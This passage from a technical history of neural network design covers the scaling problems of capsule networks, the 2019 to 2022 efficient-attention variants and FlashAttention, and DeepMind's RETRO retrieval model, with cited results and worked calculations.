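Other researchers had trouble reproducing the work. Hinton and colleagues released no code for matrix capsules, and Gritzman (2019), in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, found the same mistakes in several public versions. His own version, with a smaller configuration, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on smallNORB, compared with 91.8 per cent for the best earlier public version and the 97.8 per cent originally reported. Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017), in *Pushing the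 Limits of Capsule Networks*, measured only 68.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 2017 design, but later warned that the public code they had used differed from the original.

### A matrix for every pair

The 2017 design has a separate matrix for every pair of lower and upper capsules. With 1,152 primary capsules, ten classes and 8 × 16 matrices, that makes

1,152 × 10 × 8 × 16 = 1,474,560 weights

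between the last two layers. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would raise this to about 147 million, even with the same tiny images. If the same layers took 224 × 224 images, a usual size for ImageNet, there would be 346,112 primary capsules and the matrices would hold about 44 billion weights. No sensible designer would build that network, but avoiding it means shrinking the image a great deal before the capsules receive it, and that discards some of the detail they were meant to preserve.

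Sharing matrices between positions, as matrix capsules do, solves the problem of having too many weights, but the network still has to compute a prediction for every pair of lower capsule and class and keep it in memory during training. With 1,152 lower capsules, 1,000 classes and 16 numbers per prediction, one image produces 18.4 million numbers, or 74 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 128 images needs more than 9 gigabytes for this layer alone.

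In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues compared the computation needed for routing with that needed for the transformer's attention. For n vectors of length d in each layer, routing computation grows as n²d² and attention computation as n²d + nd². With 1,000 vectors of length 16, these formulas give 256 million and about 16 million. Attention needs less computation because it applies the same few matrices to every vector and then compares the results, whereas routing transforms each vector separately for every possible target.

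Capsules also ran poorly on GPUs and other accelerators. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argued that accelerator software depended on a small set of heavily tuned operations, which made unusual designs slow. They had encountered this problem in their own work on capsules. Convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs, but no tuned accelerator routine did what they needed. Compilers that generate new routines automatically were not a reliable substitute. In one trial on an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times slower after an hour's search. The best option they found was to build capsules from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

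Better software could recover some of this loss. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project, used compiler-generated routines to make training 2.2 times faster. A large laboratory could presumably have done better, and Google had good reason to try, since Hinton's group worked there. But later experiments raised doubts about whether routing improved accuracy at all, and faster software would not have resolved them.

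### Whether routing helps

To test routing on its own, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, kept the rest of the network the same and compared five routing algorithms with fixed, equal connections. They put a capsule layer on top of a 34-layer convolutional network and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Routing algorithm | Equal connections (%) | 3 rounds (%) | 10 rounds (%) |
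|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by agreement, 2017 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| EM routing, 2018 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Optimisation-based, 2018 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Group-equivariant, 2018 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Attention-based, 2019 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 42.6 |

Only one of the five algorithms gained from routing, and by less than the variation between runs. On smallNORB, which had provided the best evidence for capsules, no algorithm clearly beat both equal and random connections. When Paik and colleagues trained networks with routing and switched it off for testing, accuracy hardly changed. Regrouping the neurons into arbitrary capsules did no harm, which suggests that the groups did not represent particular objects as the theory required.

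A weakness of the experiment is that the 34-layer convolutional network may already do most of the recognition, leaving little for the capsules to add. Paik and colleagues tried a two-layer network in its place and also stacked up to five capsule layers, but neither change helped.

Paik and colleagues traced part of the problem to a feedback loop, as in the house example. A connection that starts slightly stronger pulls the upper capsule's output towards its own prediction, which increases the agreement and strengthens the connection again. After ten rounds, most connections were close to zero and a few were close to one. The network then assigns each part to a single whole even when the image is ambiguous. The researchers still thought capsules were worth pursuing and called for a routing algorithm that could represent uncertainty.

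*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) re-examined the comparisons from 2017. The original baseline for affNIST passed its features to fully connected layers, which treat each position separately. Gu and colleagues built an ordinary convolutional network that averaged each feature over the whole image before the final layer, as most image classifiers of the time did. It reached 94.1 per cent on the distorted digits with 5.3 million parameters, while the capsule network reached 79 per cent with 13.5 million. The better result therefore came mainly from pooling, which capsules were supposed to improve on, although this was average pooling rather than max-pooling.

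Averaging over the whole image works poorly for overlapping digits because it mixes the two together. For that test, Gu and colleagues went back to fully connected layers but used larger filters, the same size as those in the capsule network. This network scored 97.1 per cent, compared with 95.2 for the capsule network. No single convolutional network beat the capsule network on both tests, so capsules were arguably still the more versatile design, but a laboratory training a classifier for one purpose had little reason to adopt them.

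The two tests also help explain the conflicting evidence on routing. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, replacing equal connections with routing raised accuracy on overlapping digits from 90.1 to 93.3 per cent, consistent with the original paper. On distorted digits, routing lowered accuracy from 93.6 to 90.1 per cent in a version with shared matrices. Routing seems to help when the network has to decide which of two objects a stroke belongs to, and mostly to hurt otherwise.

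### Whether the tree forms

A deeper capsule network should build a taller tree for each image, with strokes forming parts and parts forming objects. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for such trees in 121 versions of the 2017 design, trained on affNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured how much the connections changed from image to image in one typical model with five capsule layers. A capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two possible targets, even though six or seven capsules in the layer above were in use. Once a capsule was active, its upward connections were largely fixed, so the network was closer to having one tree for all images than a new tree for each.

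Mitterreiter and colleagues also found that many capsules were dead, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for every image. On average, 7 per cent were dead in the second layer, 56 per cent in the third and 63 per cent in the fourth. That left about six live capsules in the fourth layer to distinguish ten digits. The appendix to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* describes a model with six capsule layers, in which 75 to 84 per cent of capsules were dead in each of the four middle layers.

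Dead capsules don't recover because the correction to a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the correction that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrix. When the output and the matrix are both close to zero, neither can grow. Attention avoids this because its weights add up to one for each receiving token, so every token gets a full share of input. In routing, the weights add up to one for each sending capsule, so an upper capsule can receive almost no input. Equal connections also avoid the problem, and Mitterreiter and colleagues found that networks using them classified images more accurately.

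These findings are more damaging than the amount of computation the matrices require. A larger budget or a better compiler would make the network faster, but adding layers would mostly add dead capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only the original design, and that capsules have no formal definition, so nobody can rule out every variant. They expected similar problems in other designs that compute their connections with a softmax, as many later ones do.

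### Later variants and GLOM

Several groups tried to fix these faults. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) changed the routing so that the training signal would survive several capsule layers. Mandal, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Using dynamic routing to extract intermediate features for developing scalable capsule networks*, used capsules to represent intermediate features instead of assigning one to each class, which made the network faster and more accurate when there were many classes. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) removed the repeated rounds of routing. None of these changes led to a capsule network that could compete on large collections of photographs.

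In 2023, the best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find for a capsule network was 60.1 per cent, from a 2019 variant with attention-based routing. The best convolutional network and the best transformer had both passed 90 per cent by then. Those models had used far more data and computation, so the 30-point gap overstates the difference between the architectures. Still, nobody had shown the original 2017 design working on ImageNet.

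Supporters now mostly defend capsules as a tool for specialised problems with little data. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) cites strong results in medical imaging and text classification, often with fewer parameters than rival designs. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many small capsule networks because capsules work well on small datasets. These successes are compatible with the negative results, since a built-in assumption about parts and poses helps most when there are too few examples to learn from. The investor blog Air Street Press argues that convolutional networks overcame their weaknesses through larger datasets and artificially varied training images, and that capsules never offered enough to justify giving up existing pretrained models.

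The original complaint, that max-pooling misses how local parts contribute to the whole image, may still be correct. *A Functorial Formulation of Neighborhood Aggregating Deep Learning* (2026) presents a theorem that, by its account, confirms this. But a network that loses this information can still be very accurate.

Hinton himself moved away from routing. In 2021 he proposed GLOM, which keeps the tree of parts and wholes but represents it with a stack of vectors for each small patch of the image, one vector for each level from small part to whole scene. Patches that belong to the same object should settle on the same vector at the object's level, so matching vectors mark out the object and the network doesn't have to connect one capsule to another. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea, not a working system, and Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had implemented it yet.

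Nine years after the 2017 paper, no leading open-weight model and no known frontier training run has used capsules. According to Air Street Press, capsules loosely resemble attention and mixture-of-experts models, which also route information selectively. Neither descends from capsules, because both predate routing by agreement.

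## The first wave of efficient attention, 2019 to 2022

Neural Turing machines and capsule networks were new designs, but after 2017 many researchers kept the transformer and changed only its attention, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. Efficient attention is any variant that avoids comparing every token with every other token.

Attention required a lot of memory for long inputs. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020) calculated in *Reformer* that a single table of attention scores for 64,000 tokens fills 16 gigabytes, which was all the memory on some GPUs of the time. BERT, Google's widely used language model from 2018, read at most 512 tokens at once. *Efficient Attention*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, lists dozens of proposed ways to make attention more efficient. Most skip pairs of tokens in a fixed pattern, use hashing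 to find the pairs that matter, compress the keys and values, or replace the softmax.

### Fixed patterns

*Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) found that most layers of a 128-layer transformer for small photographs attended to only a few positions. It therefore split attention into two operations that need less computation. In the strided pattern, one operation covers the previous l positions and the other every l-th position further back, with l close to √n for a sequence of n positions. Information from any earlier position can still reach the current one in two steps, but total computation grows as n√n. With 12,288 positions and l = 128, the last position attends to about 224 others.

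If l matches the width of an image, the two operations attend along the row and up the column. In text, the character exactly 128 places back has no special relevance, so the researchers divided the sequence into blocks instead. Each position attends to its own block and to the last few positions of every earlier block, which can carry a summary of that block.

The better sparse pattern depended on the data. On enwik8, a test that uses the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, full attention reached a loss of 1.00 bits per byte. The block pattern reached 0.99, with each training step taking 42 per cent as long, while the strided pattern did worse, at 1.13. On photographs the strided pattern was the best of the three. Child and colleagues suggested that the sparse patterns either suited the data or were easier to train. GPT-3 later alternated full attention layers with similar sparse ones.

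*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) uses a sliding window in which each token attends to w/2 neighbours on either side, so computation grows as n × w for a sequence of n tokens. Each added layer extends a token's reach by another window. Some heads (the attention operations that run side by side in a layer) leave gaps in their windows to reach further. A few chosen tokens, such as those of the question in question answering, get global attention, meaning that they attend to every token and every token attends to them.

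Standard software had no routine for this kind of banded multiplication, a similar problem to the one Barham and Isard had found with capsules. A simple version in PyTorch, a common programming library, was too slow to use, so the team wrote its own GPU code. With 41 million parameters, Longformer set a record for small models on enwik8, at 1.00 bits per byte. The team also continued training RoBERTa, an improved BERT, using the new attention on passages of up to 4,096 tokens. The resulting model beat the original RoBERTa on long-document tasks.

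*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) added random connections to the window and the global tokens. It treated tokens as points in a network and attention as the links between them. A few random links per point are enough to connect any two points by a short path. At 512 tokens, BERT scored 88.5 on a test of questions about a passage, while windows alone scored 76.4, random links alone 83.0 and the two together 85.1. Because even the combination scored below BERT, the team considered global tokens essential.

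Zaheer and colleagues also proved that sparse attention with a global token can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. But the proof sets no limit on how many layers this may take, and they described a task on which any sufficiently sparse attention pattern needs many more layers than full attention.

### Hashing

A fixed pattern misses a relevant token if it happens to lie outside the pattern. Since the softmax gives most of the weight to the highest scores, the Reformer tries to find the keys most similar to each query and ignores the rest. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket with high probability. For a vector x and a random matrix R, the bucket is the position of the largest entry in the list

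[xR, −xR]

Suppose R is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The vector (0.9, 0.3) gives the list (0.9, 0.3, −0.9, −0.3) and goes into bucket 1. The vector (0.8, 0.5) also goes into bucket 1, and (−0.2, 0.7) goes into bucket 2. The model then sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the sorted list into equal chunks and lets each token attend to its own chunk and the one before. Each token's query and key have to point in the same direction, because otherwise a bucket could contain queries but no keys. Similar vectors sometimes land in different buckets, so the model repeats the process with several random matrices.

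Kitaev and colleagues tested hashed attention on a one-layer model that had to repeat a sequence of 511 symbols. With four rounds of hashing in both training and testing, the model got 99.9 per cent of the symbols right. A model trained with full attention dropped from 100 to 92.5 per cent when they switched it to four rounds of hashing, and to 52.5 per cent with one. A model trained with hashing scored only 0.8 per cent when tested with full attention, because it had learned a different computation that worked just as well on this task.

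The Reformer also saved memory with reversible layers, whose inputs can be recomputed from their outputs during training instead of stored. A 12-layer version reached 1.05 bits per byte on enwik8. The paper does not compare it with a full transformer of that size, because training one was too slow and took too much memory.

Sorting and repeated hashing take a lot of computation, though. *Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported that the Reformer became faster than a normal transformer only on sequences longer than 2,048 tokens.

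### Compressing the keys and values

The Linformer rests on an observation about trained transformers. Wang and colleagues examined the tables of attention weights in RoBERTa and found them close to low rank, meaning that a combination of relatively few patterns reproduces most of each table. They therefore shrank the n keys and n values to k rows each, using learned matrices E and F of size k × n:

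softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ / √d) FV

The table of scores now has n × k entries, so with fixed k the computation grows in proportion to n. On four language tasks with passages of 512 tokens, RoBERTa averaged 92.25 per cent and the Linformer 91.75 with k = 128. With k = 256 and one matrix shared throughout the network, the Linformer averaged 92.30. At inference with k = 128, it was 1.5 times as fast as a transformer at 512 tokens and 20 times as fast at 65,536.

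But the longest passages in the training experiments had 4,096 tokens, so there was no evidence of quality to go with the speed at 65,536. The theory offers little reassurance either. For n tokens and a relative error of ε, one of the proofs uses k = 5 ln(n) / (ε² − ε³) rows. With 512 tokens and a 10 per cent error, k is about 3,500, nearly seven times the number of tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the assumptions behind the theory very restrictive.

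Models that generate text face a more basic obstacle. Each compressed row mixes tokens from the whole passage, including later ones, so a model learning to predict the next token could have access to the token it is supposed to predict. E also has one column for each position, which fixes the maximum length in advance.

### Removing the softmax

Without the softmax, attention would be a plain product of three matrices, which can be grouped in two ways:

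(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

On the left, the intermediate table has n × n entries, and the two multiplications take about 2n²d steps. On the right, the table has only d × d entries, and the multiplications take about 2nd² steps, which is about 156 times fewer for 10,000 tokens and a head of width 64. The softmax prevents this regrouping because it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which requires computing every score first.

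Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential of each score with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns each vector into one with only positive entries. For each entry x, they used x + 1 if x is positive and eˣ otherwise. A model that reads from left to right then needs only two running sums:

S_i = S_{i−1} + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ

z_i = z_{i−1} + φ(k_i)

Linear attention computes the output for token i as φ(q_i)ᵀS_i / φ(q_i)ᵀz_i, where S_i and z_i are running sums. This makes the model a recurrent network whose state stays the same size, so it needs no KV cache. Because each step only adds to the sums, training can still process all positions in parallel.

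The softmax had provided sharp focus. Suppose a query has 64 entries, half of them 1 and half −1. One key matches it exactly, and 1,000 others agree with it on half the entries. After division by √64, the matching key has a score of 8 and the others have a score of 0. The softmax gives the match 75 per cent of the total weight, since e⁸ is nearly 3,000. With φ, the match scores 132 and each of the others about 90, so the match gets 0.15 per cent, hardly more than an equal share. Scaling up the vectors doesn't help much, because the match can never score more than twice as high as the others.

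A trained network can choose better keys than these, but in 64 dimensions, at most 64 vectors with no negative entries can be at right angles to one another, so linear attention can't keep thousands of keys fully separate. Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that reproducing the softmax exactly would take infinitely many features.

Linear attention's results varied by task. In generating images of handwritten digits, it had a loss of 0.644 bits per pixel, compared with 0.621 for softmax attention, and was 317 times as fast. However, the softmax baseline didn't cache its earlier keys and values, so it was slower than necessary. In speech recognition, linear attention trained three times as fast but had an error rate of 8.1 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for softmax attention.

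The Performer tries to keep the softmax by estimating it. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, used the fact that, if ω is a random vector with normally distributed entries, the exponential of a score is an average of products:

exp(q·k) = E[exp(ω·q − |q|²/2) × exp(ω·k − |k|²/2)]

One factor depends only on the query and the other only on the key, so the model can draw m random vectors, use the resulting factors as features and regroup the product as before. The Performer's features are always positive, whereas the sines and cosines used in earlier methods can produce negative weights and make training unstable. The Performer also makes the random vectors perpendicular to one another, which reduces the approximation error.

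For independent random vectors, the mean squared error relative to the true value is (exp(|q + k|²) − 1)/m. This is manageable for small vectors but becomes very large for sharp matches. In the example above, with the scaling split between query and key, |q + k|² is 32 for the matching key, so the model would need about 8 × 10¹³ random vectors to bring the typical error down to the size of the quantity being estimated. A network trained with these features can learn to rely on milder scores, but it then loses some of the softmax's sharpness.

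Choromanski and colleagues found that small errors could build up across layers. On PG-19, a collection of books, the Performer matched a transformer only when they redrew the random vectors during training. It did better on proteins, where a 36-layer version was as accurate as a transformer with exact attention and much more accurate than the Reformer and the Linformer.

### Long Range Arena

By late 2020, nearly every variant had its own set of favourable tests. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, compared ten of them with the transformer on the same six tasks, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens:

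- ListOps: working out the value of a nested expression such as the maximum of several medians, with ten possible answers.
- Text: deciding whether a film review is positive, reading it one byte at a time.
- Retrieval: deciding from their bytes whether two papers are linked by a citation.
- Image: classifying a small greyscale photograph from a list of its pixels.
- Pathfinder: deciding whether a dashed line connects two circles, again from a list of pixels.
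- Path-X: the same task with 16 times as many pixels.

The largest models had six layers of width 512, or about 19 million parameters, and the image models were much smaller. None were pretrained. Every model failed completely on Path-X. State-space models, a separate family of recurrent designs, later solved it. The table gives results for nine designs on the other five tasks and an average that leaves out ListOps.

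| Attention | ListOps (%) | Average of five tasks (%) | Average without ListOps (%) | Training speed at 4,000 tokens | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 | 1.1× | 2.9 |
| Full transformer | 36.4 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 1× | 9.5 |
| Longformer | 35.6 | 53.5 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Performer | 18.0 | 51.4 | 59.8 | 5.7× | 1.1 |
| Linformer | 35.7 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 5.5× | 1.0 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 | – | – |
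| Reformer | 37.3 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 0.8× | 2.3 |
| Linear attention | 16.1 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 5.6× | 1.0 |
| Local windows only | 15.8 | 46.1 | 53.6 | 5.3× | 1.4 |

The overall ranking depends heavily on ListOps, where several designs scored only a little above chance. Without it, BigBird, the Performer and the Sparse Transformer are tied. Tay and colleagues used the same settings for every model and warned that tuning each one could change the order.

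The scores were also poor guides to language modelling. On the image task, replacing the transformer's input layer with a small convolution raised accuracy from 42 to 75 per cent, while the gap between the best and worst kinds of attention was only 6 points. Each task requires one answer after the model has read the whole input, so even designs that can't generate text could be tested. Tay and colleagues also chose tasks that depend on distant tokens, whereas in ordinary text most of the information about the next word comes from the words just before it.

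Local windows are the clearest example of the mismatch between Long Range Arena scores and language modeling results. They came last in the arena, yet Longformer set its enwik8 record using windows, some with gaps. Its larger version tied with the Sparse Transformer on enwik8 at 0.99 bits per byte, though their arena scores were more than two points apart. Researchers kept using the arena anyway, and *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reprinted the 2020 scores for comparison.

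### Why the saving was small at the frontier

Attention is only part of a transformer layer. In a layer of width d, the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs have 4d² parameters, and the small network that follows usually has 8d². At two operations per parameter, this part costs

2 × 12d² = 24d² operations per token

To compare a token's query with n keys takes 2nd operations, and to average n values takes another 2nd. The ratio of attention to the rest of the layer is therefore

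4nd / 24d² = n / (6d)

A left-to-right model needs only half the comparisons on average, which halves the ratio if the software skips the rest. The halved ratio agrees with the rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that context adds relatively little compute when d is greater than n/12. The table uses the full ratio and assumes full attention in every layer.

| Model | Tokens (n) | Width (d) | Attention relative to the rest of the layer |
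|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 3% |
| RoBERTa (base version) | 512 | 768 | 11% |
| Small research model | 4,096 | 512 | 133% |
| Sparse Transformer's test on enwik8 | 12,288 | 512 | 400% |
| Reformer's test on enwik8 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1,070% |
| Large model with a very long context | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 2,400% |

The largest measured gains came from narrow models with long inputs, where attention takes up most of the computation. Frontier models in 2020 were wide and had short inputs. Even if attention had required no computation, GPT-3's training compute would have fallen by less than 3 per cent. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the earlier scaling-law example, an approximation that raised the loss by 0.14 per cent would have cancelled that saving. Results reported to two decimal places, as most are for enwik8, don't show differences that small.

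Widening a model reduces attention's share of the arithmetic, so as long as contexts stayed short, each larger generation of models had less to gain from efficient attention. But running time depends on more than arithmetic. At 512 tokens, the Linformer ran 1.5 times as fast as a transformer, although attention accounts for only about a tenth of the arithmetic at RoBERTa's usual width. Much of the speedup presumably came from moving less data.

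### FlashAttention

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller but faster memory on the chip. Standard attention code writes the n × n table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the weights, and reads them again to average the values. The processor spends much of this time waiting. Tri Dao and colleagues argued in *FlashAttention* (2022) that earlier work on efficient attention had reduced the number of operations but tended to ignore these reads and writes, and so often failed to save time.

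Their algorithm computes exactly the same attention without ever storing the table. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into fast memory, computes their scores there and moves on to the next block. The difficulty is that the softmax divides by a total over all keys, which the algorithm doesn't know until the end. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far (m), the total of the exponentials (t) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, it updates them to

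m′ = max(m, highest s_j)

t′ = e^(m − m′) t + Σⱼ e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σⱼ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

After the last block, o/t is the exact output. For example, if the first block has scores of 2 and 0, the highest score m is 2 and the total t is 1 + e⁻² = 1.135. If the next block has scores of 3 and 1, m becomes 3 and t becomes e⁻¹ × 1.135 + 1 + e⁻² = 1.553, which equals the total computed over all four scores at once.

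Kitaev and colleagues had already pointed out in the Reformer paper that exact attention doesn't need to store the full table. Their baseline processed one query at a time, though they thought it might be less efficient. FlashAttention saved both memory and time. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention, and its memory use grows only in proportion to n. Its traffic with main memory still grows with n², but the multiplier is on the order of d²/M, where d is the width of the head and M is the size of the fast memory. For a head of width 64 and a fast memory that holds 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about 0.08.

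FlashAttention removed much of the case for approximations. It eliminated the memory problem that had motivated the Reformer, with no loss of accuracy. An approximation five times as fast as standard attention was only about twice as fast as FlashAttention, and it needed equally well-tuned GPU code to keep even that lead. Fixed patterns could use the same technique by skipping whole blocks, and Dao and colleagues built a block-sparse version that was faster still. Hashing and scattered random links were harder to adapt to this block structure.

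FlashAttention did not change the number of comparisons, so very long inputs still took a lot of compute. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports training times for small models that used FlashAttention's successor, FlashAttention-2, with the same number of training tokens at every context length. A model with 20 million parameters took about 5 GPU hours to train at short lengths and about 8 at longer ones, with most of the increase beyond 8,000 tokens. So even in a tiny model, exact attention was practical at lengths that had seemed to require an approximation in 2020.

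### Uses outside frontier models

The variants lasted longest where inputs were long and models were narrow. At 4,096 tokens and a width of 768, attention takes 89 per cent as much compute as the rest of the layer, so avoiding it saves a substantial amount. Longformer fits this case and became a common choice for long documents. *Lawformer* (2021) used it for Chinese legal texts, and *Efficient Document Embeddings via Self-Contrastive Bregman Divergence Learning* (2023) adapted it to legal and biomedical documents. A version that also generates text set a record for summarising scientific papers, and *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) used that version to handle long inputs.

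BigBird's inventors applied it to DNA, where longer context improved the prediction of regions that control genes. *Deep is a Luxury We Don't Have* (2022) used the Performer's attention on high-resolution mammograms because it was simpler and made fewer assumptions than the Reformer and other alternatives. The Reformer has fewer recorded uses, although *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) still compared it with standard image transformers.

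In mid-2023, *Efficient Attention* concluded that no variant had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. No known frontier run has used the Reformer's hashing, the Linformer's compression or the Performer's random features. Sparse patterns and linear attention came back in altered form in large models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax, partly because contexts grew to a million tokens and attention came to use the most compute.

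## Retrieval built into the model: RETRO, from 2021

Efficient attention changed how a transformer handles long inputs, but not where it stores facts. An ordinary language model stores all its facts in its parameters, so storing more facts generally requires a larger model. A larger model needs more computation for every token, including tokens that require no facts.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a retrieval-enhanced model from DeepMind that looks up passages in an external text database while it predicts. The aim was to separate knowledge from computation by keeping most facts in the database, where a fairly small network could look them up when needed. Developers could then update the model's knowledge by editing the database and inspect the passages behind any output.

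Two earlier systems had tried this on a smaller scale. kNN-LM, by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues, stores a vector for every token in a text, finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. REALM, by Kelvin Guu and colleagues, trains the search system together with the language model, so it has to keep recomputing the database's vectors during training. Both methods were hard to scale. Borgeaud and colleagues wanted a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens, and they calculated that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes of vectors for Wikipedia's 4 billion.

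### How RETRO reads a passage

RETRO saves space by working with chunks of 64 tokens. Each database entry holds one chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. The entry's key is the average of the vectors that BERT produces for the first chunk. With one key per chunk, the whole database has 28 billion keys, and the index for Wikipedia shrinks from 15 terabytes to 215 gigabytes.

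BERT stays frozen, so the keys never change. DeepMind could therefore find the nearest neighbours of every training chunk in advance and store them with the training data. The distance between a chunk C and a database chunk N is

d(C, N) = |BERT(C) − BERT(N)|²

The time an approximate search takes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, and is about 10 milliseconds for the full database. During training, RETRO received the two nearest entries for each chunk. The search skipped entries from the same document as the chunk, because they might have contained the text the model was supposed to predict.

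In one of the published samples, the first chunk is the opening of *Hamlet*, up to the point where Bernardo is about to speak for the second time. The model then continues as follows:

1. BERT turns the chunk into a key, and the search returns two copies of the play with slightly different formatting. Each entry has 128 tokens, so the model now has 256 retrieved tokens.
2. A small encoder, a transformer with two layers, reads each entry separately. It also attends to the main network's vectors for the first chunk, so its reading of the entry depends on what the model is writing. It produces 256 vectors, E₁.
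3. The main network writes the second chunk. In every third layer from the sixth onwards, each position attends to the earlier tokens as usual and then to E₁. This second step is ordinary attention, except that the keys and values come from the retrieved vectors.
4. When the second chunk is complete, it becomes the query for a new search.

RETRO continued the scene with only a few mistakes. With retrieval switched off, the same model made up a conversation in which Francisco kept repeating "Approach me not".

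The design also has to prevent the model from seeing a token before predicting it. The neighbours of the first chunk depend on all 64 of its tokens, so they could reveal later tokens to earlier positions. RETRO therefore lets only positions 64 to 127 attend to these neighbours, E₁. At position 64, the model has already read the whole first chunk and is predicting token 65. At position 128, the end of the second chunk, it switches to that chunk's neighbours, E₂. Positions 1 to 63 receive no retrieved text. Borgeaud and colleagues called this chunked cross-attention. Each position attends to at most 256 retrieved vectors, however large the database is.

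### Results in 2021

DeepMind trained RETRO at four sizes, from 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters, and compared each with an ordinary transformer. The retrieval parts increased the parameter count by 30 per cent in the smallest model but only 8 per cent in the largest. RETRO had a lower loss at every size, and the gain did not shrink as the models grew. On some datasets, adding retrieval lowered the loss about as much as using ten times as many parameters.

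The best-known result is from the Pile, a large collection of books, code, web pages and other text. According to the paper's abstract, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. In the detailed comparison, RETRO beat both Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion) on most of the test sets. Borgeaud and colleagues left out GPT-3 because the other two had outperformed it on nearly every part of the Pile, so parity with GPT-3 is an inference. RETRO failed to beat its own 7-billion-parameter baseline on mathematics problems and technical chat logs, probably because the retrieved passages didn't help.

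On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers, a fine-tuned RETRO gave exactly the right answer 45.5 per cent of the time. The baseline, which was given no passages, scored 30.4 per cent. Fusion-in-Decoder, an earlier system designed for question answering, reached 51.4 per cent.

Laboratories could also add retrieval to a model they had already trained. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention layers, using 3 per cent as many sequences as the original training. The resulting model performed almost as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch. A laboratory with a large transformer could have tested the design fairly cheaply, so the cost of a full training run doesn't explain why nobody adopted it.

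### How much RETRO copied

A model that can search its training data has an advantage if that data includes the test passages. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Borgeaud and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. RETRO's perplexity was 14.95 with a tenth of the database and 3.92 with all of it. The researchers attributed part of this improvement to test passages that their duplicate filter missed.

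Borgeaud and colleagues tested how much of RETRO's gain came from leakage, meaning test text that also appeared in the training data. They found the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, then recalculated the loss using only the chunks with little overlap. Overlap helped RETRO more than it helped the baseline, but RETRO still had a lower loss on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. It also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after DeepMind collected the data. The researchers concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of the gain.

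Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, repeated the analysis for individual tokens. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version and found that retrieval lowered the loss by 11 per cent overall, by 42 per cent on computer code and by only 3 per cent on Wikipedia. They also grouped tokens by the length of the run ending at each one that matched a retrieved passage. Tokens that completed a matching run of five had an average loss only 6 per cent of that for tokens with no match. For tokens with no match, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from tokens that the retrieved text contained.

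The two analyses are compatible. A 64-token chunk can share a name, a date and a stock phrase with its neighbours without sharing any run longer than eight tokens. Such a chunk counts as new text in the first analysis, while the second attributes gains from retrieval only to the fragments that match.

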